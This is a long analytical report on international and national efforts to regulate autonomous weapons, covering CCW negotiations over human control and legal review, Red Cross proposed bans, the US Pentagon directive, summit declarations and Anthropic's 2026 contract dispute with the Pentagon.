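- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, and/or give it a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
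- Confine it to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Some of these measures require less than they seem to. The "and/or" in the fourth measure means that a drone with no radio link could comply by destroying itself at the end of its flight, even though nobody could call off an attack before then. Restricting use to military objects adds little to the principle of distinction, so ICRC (2026) recommended a tighter restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

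By September the order of the key words had changed, and both the chair and Türkiye spoke of "control and human judgment". On 3 September the speaker from Nottingham University had noticed that the draft no longer had "human" before "control". Stop Killer Robots was less troubled, because it thought the draft still recognised that people exercise the control. Human Rights Watch likewise reads the final report as affirming human control. The new wording could still matter later, because it gives governments some room to argue that software can supply part of the control.

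Another dispute concerned the words "as feasible", which the draft of 3 September used to qualify a paragraph on the factors that shape human judgement. Sri Lanka protested that the phrase turned "an imperative legal duty into a discretionary operational preference", and that an army under pressure could use it to justify strikes nobody monitored. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the whole list of measures as optional. The chair moved these paragraphs to an informal session without observers that evening, so the public record does not show who gave way.

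The measure on mission parameters survived in some form as paragraph 36D. In the draft of 3 September, the chair had replaced vague terms such as "substantially" with "material", a standard that the United Kingdom considered more familiar to lawyers who review weapons. Türkiye understands the paragraph to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Under that reading, a drone could fly around a jammer, but presumably could not start searching for targets in the next valley if it found its assigned valley empty.

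### Legal review and testing

The draft said in December that states "should" conduct legal reviews. By September this had become "must", qualified by a reference to each state's own obligations. The combination is odd because it adds nothing for parties to Additional Protocol I, and states outside the protocol can reply that they have no such obligation. Türkiye, which is not a party, complained on 3 September that the draft still borrowed phrases from Article 36. Ukraine took the opposite view, according to the United Nations transcript of the preceding debate. Because some states outside the protocol have effective reviews and some parties have none, Ukraine treated review as "an emerging standard" that the elements could help to develop.

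Under the December draft, states should also review any modification to an approved weapon that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets. These reviews would matter more than the original one for a drone whose developers retrain its classifier every few weeks. The United States said on 3 September that it could not accept the provision, and Russia wanted to delete it as redundant. Brazil called it "absolutely central" and recalled that the United States had earlier offered alternative wording.

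The December text called for testing through "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments, plus guidance and training for commanders and operators. Ukraine wanted the simulations to reproduce actual combat conditions. The United Kingdom thought simulations might be unnecessary where other evidence could establish how a weapon performs. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the March session, proposed making all the measures in this part of the text legal requirements.

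The most consequential fight was over four technical terms. The chair's text in the last week required systems to be reliable, predictable, explainable and traceable. The Nottingham speaker offered working definitions:

- A reliable system probably functions correctly.
- Users can anticipate a predictable system's behaviour under foreseeable conditions.
- People can understand an explainable system's inputs and outputs.
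- Investigators can reconstruct afterwards what a traceable system did.

Türkiye argued that nobody can guarantee that a system that learns will be absolutely predictable. Israel found "traceable" unclear. Both Israel and the United States wanted the whole sub-paragraph deleted, though the United States was willing to work on the terms. The United Kingdom noted that the terms have no distinct legal meaning. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law without being able to predict a weapon's effects, for instance when estimating civilian harm. Pakistan doubted that anyone could establish accountability without traceability. It accepted a qualifier such as "adequately", which would have answered Türkiye's objection.

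The chair, In den Bosch, dropped "explainable" on 3 September. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report contains none of the four terms. The chair's summary a week later describes a more modest requirement in their place, with measures that depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The December wording was stronger, since states were to ensure that commanders and operators actually understood the use and effects. He changed it because an understanding is "difficult to ensure".

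Under the text, states should also counter unintended bias, for example in training data, and automation bias in operators. Negotiations made this wording slightly firmer. Negotiators first replaced "as much as possible" with "as feasible", then dropped the qualifier after the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that "should" was weak enough on its own.

### Accountability

The elements repeat the group's 2019 principle that people, not machines, are accountable for decisions about autonomous weapons. The December draft added ways to carry it out: interfaces that operators can understand, written guidance, training, and an internal mechanism to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law.

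The September draft no longer mentioned investigation and reporting, because the chair wanted to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". The United States then asked to replace "must" with "need to" in what remained, explaining that it had kept "must" for sentences that reflect "a current legal obligation" and did not think this one did. Russia preferred "are encouraged to", while Panama wanted to keep "must" as a guarantee of accountability.

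### Changes from December to September

The table tracks the main provisions across the drafts. The last column is based on the chair's summary, Türkiye's statement and Human Rights Watch's account of the final text. "No change reported" means that none of these sources mentions a change, but all three are selective, so the exact wording may still have changed.

| Provision | December 2025 | July to 3 September 2026 | Final report |
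|---|---|---|---|
| Effects that people cannot anticipate | Use prohibited | Prohibition kept; United States sought significant edits | Chair mentions prohibitions without listing them |
| Predictability and explainability | Neither term used | Both in the text, then "explainable" cut | Both gone, with reliability and traceability |
| Restriction to military objectives | Use only against "military objects" | ICRC sought a limit to objectives by nature | No change reported |
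| Deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction or similar | No change reported | No change reported |
| Changes of mission parameters | No "significant" change without human intervention | "Material" replaced vaguer terms | Covered in paragraph 36D |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if lawful use is impossible | Deleted | No change reported |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | Kept; Russia sought deletion | References removed |
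| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No change reported | Reference removed |

The removal of design and development is the change most relevant to technical safeguards. Brazil had argued that design is the critical phase, because that is when engineers determine whether anyone can comply with the rules later. Russia considered the paragraph redundant and instead proposed language from 2019, under which states would consider during design and testing the risk of civilian casualties.

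Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The summary by In den Bosch has a slightly wider phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", which some lawyers would read to include human rights law.

### What "must" commits a state to

Türkiye made the fullest statement of interpretation, shortly before the group adopted the report. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It reads "must" in the text as describing a state's existing duties, without extending them. It does not accept that these passages reflect customary law, which would bind it even as a non-party. It also holds that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, and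 that nothing in the report obliges a government to share source code or training data. The chair agreed to Türkiye's request to put the statement on the record.

Türkiye's statement does not change what other governments accepted, but much of it is uncontroversial. France, Portugal and Denmark had also stressed that the group was not writing a treaty, and the American explanation of "must" is close to Türkiye's. In 2027 and 2028, Türkiye may resist moves towards a binding instrument. Its statement said the group's work should not become a step towards one, and Türkiye could block such an instrument under the consensus rule.

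Austria was unhappy for the opposite reason. According to a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, it said that the outcome was well below its expectations, that important paragraphs had gone, and that fundamental changes had been "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute". Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States as the states that insisted on weaker wording. States disagree about how late the objections came. Russia said on 3 September that it had never before heard the American objection to "regardless of the technology used", while the United States replied that it had raised the point whenever the subject came up. But the phrase about loss of life was new on the final day.

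Austria still considered the common understandings "no minor feat" and wanted a treaty negotiation to start from them. In August, before the final round of cuts, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had found that the July draft captured much of the substance of three years' discussion. Germany and Ireland have said on record that they expect to return to the subjects of manufacture and transfer when negotiations begin. The report recommends the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so opponents can reopen them as well.

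## Should the rules be binding, and what should they forbid?

Governments disagree about both the legal form of an instrument and its content, and the two disputes are hard to separate. A protocol that only repeated existing humanitarian law would require little new of its opponents, who already accept that law. But many supporters want a protocol to add new limits, above all a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to target people directly. A state that sees no need for such limits has little reason to accept a binding protocol that would make them law.

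### The case for a protocol

Supporters of a protocol want clearer instructions than humanitarian law's general rules provide. The duty to take precautions does not specify how many hours a drone may search for targets, so each army sets its own limit. Austria warned in September 2026 that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, according to a United Nations transcript. ICRC (2026) adds that new rules would spare developers costly redesigns. These are good reasons for detailed rules, but they don't show that the rules must be binding. A voluntary text with a six-hour limit would give an engineer clearer guidance than a treaty that demanded "context-appropriate" control.

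The wish for equal limits is a better reason for a treaty. A government gives up a useful weapon more readily if its rivals must give it up too, and a promise that those rivals can drop at will offers less assurance. But a protocol binds only the states that join it. Singapore told the September meeting that many see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that one without the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". According to 日本時事新聞, Japan took a similar view in 2024, when it asked for effective rules rather than legally binding provisions. If China, Russia and North Korea stayed out of a protocol, Japan would accept limits that its neighbours did not.

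Supporters reply that a ban can influence even states that never join, by making a weapon disreputable. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely developed and used the weapon. Its examples are the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on exploding bullets and the Convention's protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 parties in May 2026.

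Anti-personnel mines are a less encouraging precedent. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty that bans them, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because they had never depended on them. Drones with growing autonomy are already part of the war in Ukraine, and a stigma on them would have to survive the same pressure as the stigma on mines. It could still have some effect. India seems to think so, since in September it asked states to avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies".

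The comparison with lasers also explains why supporters are in a hurry. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that if states wait, "we will be overtaken by technological developments" (report carried by ThePrint).

### The American case for a voluntary text

The United States set out its objections in a working paper of 4 November 2026. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the US argued that a voluntary text would be quicker to adopt and update, and would avoid a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify a treaty.

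The point about updating is the most persuasive of these, because treaties are slow to change. States took until 1996 to amend the Convention's 1980 mine protocol. But while a required testing method could be obsolete within a few years, a ban on targeting people would need revision only if better sensors made it unnecessary. The American timetable weakens the claim about speed, since it allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version. The Convention has always had separate regimes, and a voluntary text would similarly divide states into those that follow it and those that don't.

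The United States also argued that nobody has shown these weapons to be indiscriminate by nature or to cause excessive injury, and that the need for new bans remains unproven. The Convention is based on the principles against these two harms, so the United States was in effect saying that the weapons do not qualify for a ban. Few supporters of a treaty claim that all of them do. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes an ICRC official as saying that the organisation wants to ban only two categories. The Convention also covers weapons that are not unlawful in themselves, such as mines and incendiary weapons, which its protocols allow under certain conditions.

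American diplomats also object to any fixed standard of human control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes their argument that the right amount of human judgement depends on the system and the mission. A defensive counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition circling over a city. They also argue that fixed standards would disadvantage their forces against adversaries who ignore the standards. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Six months later it joined the consensus on "control and human judgment" and praised those paragraphs, but it did not change its position on the legal form of the rules.

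One of the United States' older objections has also weakened. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was not the right time to negotiate, partly because states had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing. The expert group has since agreed on a definition, which the United States welcomed.

A voluntary text might not attract the states that reject a treaty. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign a non-binding joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain early in 2026.

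### Russia, China, India and Israel

Russia holds that existing law is enough. On 8 September 2026 its delegate said that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations transcript. He called human control important for complying with the law, but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". This position, though consistent, makes it very hard to show that a state has breached the requirement of control. A state could launch a drone with no radio link, such as the V2U, and claim that a person controlled it by choosing its search area beforehand.

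China says that it supports a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", by which it means after states agree on definitions and scope. It would ban only "unacceptable" systems. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) lists the five features that a weapon must have, all at once, to fall into this category under a Chinese working paper of 2022:

- It is lethal.
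- It is fully autonomous, so nobody can intervene.
- Nobody can terminate its operation.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves in ways that people do not control.

A weapon that met all five conditions would already be unlawful because of the fourth, so the Chinese ban would add nothing to existing law. A manufacturer could also escape the ban by adding a timer that switches the weapon off. In the same year, China (2022) called for a balance between "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns". Its abstentions in the General Assembly in 2025 and 2026 fit this position, since a vote in favour would have meant supporting faster progress than it wants. Even if China joined the negotiations, it would not necessarily support the bans the Red Cross proposes.

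India also wants more time. In September 2026 it asked for a mandate to continue "deliberations" and for a forum in which governments could compare how they apply the agreed elements. It wanted any future framework to leave room for legitimate research and to recognise that states face different threats. Israel said little beyond calling the Convention the most appropriate forum and stressing that the agreed elements leave their legal status open. Edwards reports that Stop Killer Robots counts Israel among about a dozen opponents of a binding instrument.

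### Negotiating before settling the form

Several European governments would start negotiating and decide later which parts should be binding. Norway told the September meeting that a binding instrument should be one aim, but the mandate should also leave room for guidelines and other practical measures. Switzerland wants binding law within the Convention and is open to combining it with political commitments. France was willing to negotiate, but would accept a lesser mandate if others could not agree to negotiations.

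This approach has wide support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Seventy of them are parties to the Convention, more than half of its 128 members. The same tracker lists 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument, so some of these must be outside the Convention. Edwards reports that Stop Killer Robots also gave the figure of 130 when the Review Conference opened. The count it published later that week was 98.

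A mixed instrument would answer the American point about updating. A short protocol could contain the bans, and a separate voluntary document could set out methods for testing and training that states could revise every year. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard criticises the debate for stalling over whether to have a treaty at all. The risk for treaty supporters is that the need for consensus would leave only existing law in the protocol and move everything new into the voluntary document.

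### The two-tier approach

Spain and France said in September that the agreed elements follow the two-tier structure, with bans on some weapons and rules for the rest. Others thought that little remained of the bans. The December draft had recognised the prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Brazil complained that the final text no longer did, and the ICRC confirmed this. Norway also regretted that the text does not require a person to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets, so paragraph 36D evidently requires less than that.

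Listing prohibitions is less controversial than it sounds. In 2023 the United States itself proposed some, in draft articles on autonomous weapons written with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The articles ruled out weapons designed to attack civilians or spread terror among them, and weapons whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm. They also listed measures to help armies comply, such as testing and training. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that a paper with the same title was before the group again that year.

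All these prohibitions restate existing law, because a weapon designed to kill civilians is unlawful whether or not it is autonomous. Restating the law can still help the officials who review weapons, but it does not settle any of the cases on which governments disagree. The main dispute over the first tier is whether it should also prohibit weapons that an army could sometimes use lawfully.

### What the Red Cross would forbid

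The ICRC proposes two bans and a set of limits. One ban would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC's 2026 position paper compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". The ICRC is most concerned about software that continues to learn after launch, and about swarms whose drones interact in ways nobody programmed. It accepts that people can predict a complex swarm's behaviour only in terms of probabilities, and doubts that this would be enough for a commander.

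But gunners also work with probabilities. They don't know where a particular shell will land, only how widely shells scatter, and the law allows them to fire if that spread is acceptable for the target. An autonomous weapon could pass the same test if trials had established how often it errs and in what conditions. A weapon whose error rate changes in a town or season it was not tested in is a much harder problem. The scope of the ban also depends on what "explain" means. If someone must be able to give the reason for each decision, the ban would cover most weapons that rely on a large neural network to recognise targets. If users need only know the weapon's limits, many of those weapons could comply.

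The other ban would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The wording the ICRC submitted in August 2026 resembles the definition in the mine-ban treaty. It would prohibit developing or using a weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. A weapon that targets tanks would remain lawful, even though tanks have crews. A drone that targets motorcycles would be a borderline case, because part of what its sensors detect is the rider.

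The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status depends on context and can change within seconds. A soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender may move much like one who is about to shoulder it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it to mean a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base keeps legal protection if he means to sell them for his own profit, but loses it while he is helping the enemy. The ICRC also warns that a swarm unable to recognise the wounded could leave no survivors, which might violate the ban on "no quarter" warfare.

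This reasoning does not show that every such attack would be unlawful, and the ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic situations without a significant risk of violations. An opponent of the ban could point to a trench line that all civilians left long ago, where distinguishing civilians from soldiers would be easy, though recognising a wounded or surrendering soldier would still be difficult. The ban would also require an army to give up one of its few ways of striking the enemy with drones where jamming cuts radio links and much of the enemy force moves on foot.

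Armies could use all other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and for a limited time within a limited area. People would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off, or, where necessary, the weapons would have to destroy or neutralise themselves. To explain the restriction on targets, the ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops in the morning but returns to civilian service before the strike. It says earlier drafts, including that of December 2025, contained this restriction.

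Soldiers in Ukraine often travel in ordinary cars and vans, which would be off limits under this rule. That could give armies a reason to use them. But an operator who had identified one as a lawful target could still order a strike on it with another weapon.

The table applies the Chinese and Red Cross proposals to four weapons, on a plain reading of each.

| Weapon | China's five conditions | Red Cross proposals |
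|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun defending a ship from missiles | Allowed, since the crew can stop it | Allowed, with supervision |
| Harpy searching for radars | Allowed, since it looks for one kind of military object | Allowed within limits of time and area, away from civilians |
| Drone without a radio link that attacks vehicles | Allowed unless it is also indiscriminate and evolves beyond control | Allowed only against vehicles that are military by nature, away from civilians |
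| Drone that searches for human shapes | Allowed on the same condition | Banned |

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for the same two bans. In its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch also asked for a ban on weapons that target people, but accepted that it could wait until negotiations.

### Human dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think that a machine should not kill a person even if it never makes a mistake. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reports that Guterres and Spoljaric warned in August 2026 of a "moral red line", by which they meant "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Heyns argued in his 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they are neither moral nor mortal. Unlike a soldier, software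 that matches a heat signature to a profile cannot recognise the enemy as a human being or decide not to shoot, so it treats its victim as a thing.

The best reply is that much of modern warfare is no more personal. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates without seeing anyone, and it is hard to say why a soldier who dies that way has been shown more respect than one killed by an autonomous weapon. The crew did at least choose the place and moment, but that is a difference of degree. A drone programmed to attack anyone in a particular trench for the next ten minutes is not very different from a barrage on the same trench.

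The dignity argument supports a ban on anti-personnel weapons much better than a ban on weapons that target radars. It does not depend on error rates, so better technology cannot refute it. For the same reason, it is unlikely to persuade a government that cares more about how many people die than about how they are killed. The ICRC's position paper bases its case for the ban on humanitarian law rather than ethics, so the proposal does not depend on the dignity argument.

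### The responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned of its limits, and they cannot foresee what a system that learns will do. The commander gave the order but did not control the choice of target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are not fully responsible for their own actions.

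The usual reply to Sparrow's argument is that the commander who launches the weapon is responsible. A commander who launches it without knowing how it will behave is reckless, and one who does know can answer for the result. American diplomats make a version of this argument when they say that the people who design, approve and use a weapon remain accountable. Sparrow's argument is also about machines that act for reasons of their own, which a munition that homes in on a radar signal does not do.

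This reply covers most cases, but not one in which a commander tests a weapon properly and uses it as instructed, and it still kills a family. Courts would probably treat this as an accident, as they would if an ordinary missile malfunctioned. The state might have to pay compensation, but nobody would have committed a crime. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often such accidents happen, and autonomous weapons could make them common.

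New rules could also narrow a practical gap. Investigators need records to establish whether a commander was reckless, but the agreed elements no longer require systems to be traceable. Having a person approve each strike does not solve the problem by itself. The Lieber Institute article cites Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends people as targets. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each recommendation, although about 10 per cent were wrong. In such a case, a person can be held responsible for an error they had little opportunity to prevent.

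### Easier wars and wider spread

Autonomous weapons could make it easier to start a war, because a leader who risks fewer soldiers faces less opposition at home. They could also make a crisis harder to stop, if weapons on both sides react to each other before anyone can intervene. ICRC (2021) listed escalation among its concerns. But the argument about casualties applies equally to cruise missiles and remotely operated drones, and protecting one's own soldiers is normally good. China's 2022 paper lists fewer combatant casualties among the benefits military AI should bring. A ban on anti-personnel weapons would do little about either danger, since a state can start a war, or lose control of one, with drones that attack only tanks and ships.

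The ICRC warns that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could proliferate to armed groups and criminals, and that police could start using them. In policing, human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and matching someone to a target profile cannot establish that these conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, adds that a weapon able to tell people apart would be more effective for genocide.

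Sceptics can reply that a treaty between states will not stop a group from building weapons with cheap drones and image-recognition software that are already available. A ban could still keep governments from mass-producing more reliable weapons, which others could then steal, buy or copy. To do so, it would need to cover manufacture and transfer, which the agreed elements leave out.

### Precision

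The main humanitarian argument on the other side is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. The United States stated in its November 2026 paper that appropriate use of autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack them, and that hampering such innovation would defeat the Convention's purpose. Russia also sees humanitarian advantages. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, goes further, arguing that robots could behave better than soldiers.

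A missile that steers itself into a rocket launcher does less damage to the surrounding houses than a dozen unguided shells. But an accurate weapon will still kill a farmer if it mistakes him for a fighter. There is little evidence about how well autonomous weapons tell fighters from civilians because, as the ICRC notes, armies have mostly used them against military objects and away from civilians. Success in those conditions is good evidence for allowing such uses, as the ICRC's proposals would, but weak evidence about how a drone would perform when looking for people in a town.

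Greater precision can also lead to more attacks. In Gaza, according to the Lieber Institute article, Israeli rules reportedly accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking Hamas member, and Lavender produced tens of thousands of possible targets. Total civilian harm depends on how many targets a military attacks and how many civilian deaths it accepts per strike, as well as on the accuracy of each strike.

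The American case also covers technologies other than the weapons in dispute. In 2018 the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* listed several ways automation could protect civilians. Munitions could deactivate themselves after a set time, software could alert commanders to nearby civilians or estimate the damage from a strike, and better defences could give soldiers more time before they have to shoot. An army could use all of these while a person approved every target. Only one item on the list, automating target selection and engagement, requires an autonomous weapon.

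## What limits have states and companies set for themselves?

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but some governments have written rules for their own forces, and groups of governments have endorsed shared principles. Some AI companies also restrict how armies may use their products. All these limits are voluntary, so their value depends partly on whether outsiders can check compliance and how quickly the governments and companies can drop them.

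### The American directive

The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It sets conditions for designing, testing, approving and using autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018, quoted in the primer, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and adds that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. This is in line with the American objection to any fixed standard. An officer can also exercise this judgement before launch, by deciding when, where and why to send a munition to hunt radars, even if nobody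 approves the individual strike. Just Security notes that the standard has no formal or agreed definition, which makes it hard to prove that anyone has broken it.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. A drone with no radio link couldn't ask, so it would have to break off. The interface must show trained operators what the weapon will do and how to switch off its functions. Engineers must use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, which require AI to be traceable and reliable.

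The United States therefore requires of its own engineers much of what it asked the expert group in September 2026 to delete. The directive requires a legal review when a military service modifies a weapon, although American diplomats rejected a similar provision in Geneva. One likely reason is that the Pentagon interprets its own directive, while other governments could cite an international text against the United States.

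### Approvals, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must confirm that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that there is a plan for testing. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. By then, the weapon must have undergone realistic tests that allow for enemy countermeasures, engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and lawyers must have finished their review. If the military later substantially changes the algorithms, the targets or the intended surroundings, the weapon needs both approvals again.

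The testing duties also cover weapons exempt from senior review. After the first operational trials, engineers must test further software changes to check that critical safety features still work, which matters for a classifier that developers retrain often. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable.

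Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and fire only at equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

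Under the directive, a Phalanx gun that protects a warship from missiles is exempt from senior review. Drones like most of those with machine vision in Ukraine are also exempt, provided that an operator picks the target. A Harpy or a drone that searches for human shapes would need the review, but the directive does not prohibit either.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the testing duties and the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews still apply. The directive also does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not cover the CIA either, although the agency has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

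Congress can check some of this. According to the primer, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver and tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Until the end of 2029, it must also give the committees a yearly report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The public learns much less. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons have passed, failed or skipped the process. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct official statement that it had not.

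The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Yearly revision could keep the testing rules current, which is the American argument for voluntary texts in general, but it also gives every administration a regular opportunity to relax those rules.

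### Britain and France

Unlike the United States, Britain and France say there are weapons they will not build. Britain's defence AI policy of 2022 opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. This is less strict than it sounds, because the life cycle includes design and testing, and people are involved in those stages for every weapon. The government has also said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon, without which nobody can check whether Britain has any.

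France draws a clearer line, but one that excludes very little. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from "partially autonomous" ones. A fully autonomous weapon could change its own rules of operation and attack beyond the limits its commanders had set. France has renounced such weapons, but few officers would want them anyway. It allows partially autonomous weapons, which can identify and engage targets within a framework set by a human commander. The Harpy would presumably fall into this group.

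Both positions are government policy, so a new minister could change them by issuing a statement. Because the positions are public, a reversal would at least be visible.

### Shared declarations

Governments have made joint promises at a series of international summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands started in 2023, and in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States launched the declaration at the first summit and issued a revised version that November.

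| Commitment | Endorsed by | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended; Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 states by November 2024, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan | China, India and Russia, among others |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, which attended; Russia |
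| Declaration of the summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine | China, Israel, Russia and the United States |

The Political Declaration resembles a short, international version of Directive 3000.09. States that endorse it say they should conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems across their life cycles and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It covers all military AI, including software that recommends targets as well as weapons. It doesn't prohibit any weapon or set up a body to collect reports or examine complaints.

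An endorser can therefore ignore the declaration without outsiders being able to prove it. The summit texts have the same weakness, although the Spanish one encouraged governments to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. States can also leave as easily as they joined. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts but, after a change of president, refused the next one without formally withdrawing from anything. The declarations have probably been most useful to states that had no policy of their own and could copy one.

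### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to hold the US military to a stricter limit than the military's own. In late 2024 it had become the first major AI laboratory to agree to work on classified American military networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a later court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

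In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons without putting troops and civilians at risk. His objection is narrower than the dignity argument against these weapons, because it would no longer apply if the technology became reliable enough. In the same statement, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

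The Pentagon said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The immediate dispute was therefore more about who should decide than about a planned weapon, and officials did not want a supplier to be able to veto a lawful military operation. Anthropic's worry is also reasonable, because American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

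In response, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar its contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). This label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

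Anthropic challenged two parallel designations in different courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. The appeals court was applying a procurement law, so its decision does not settle whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

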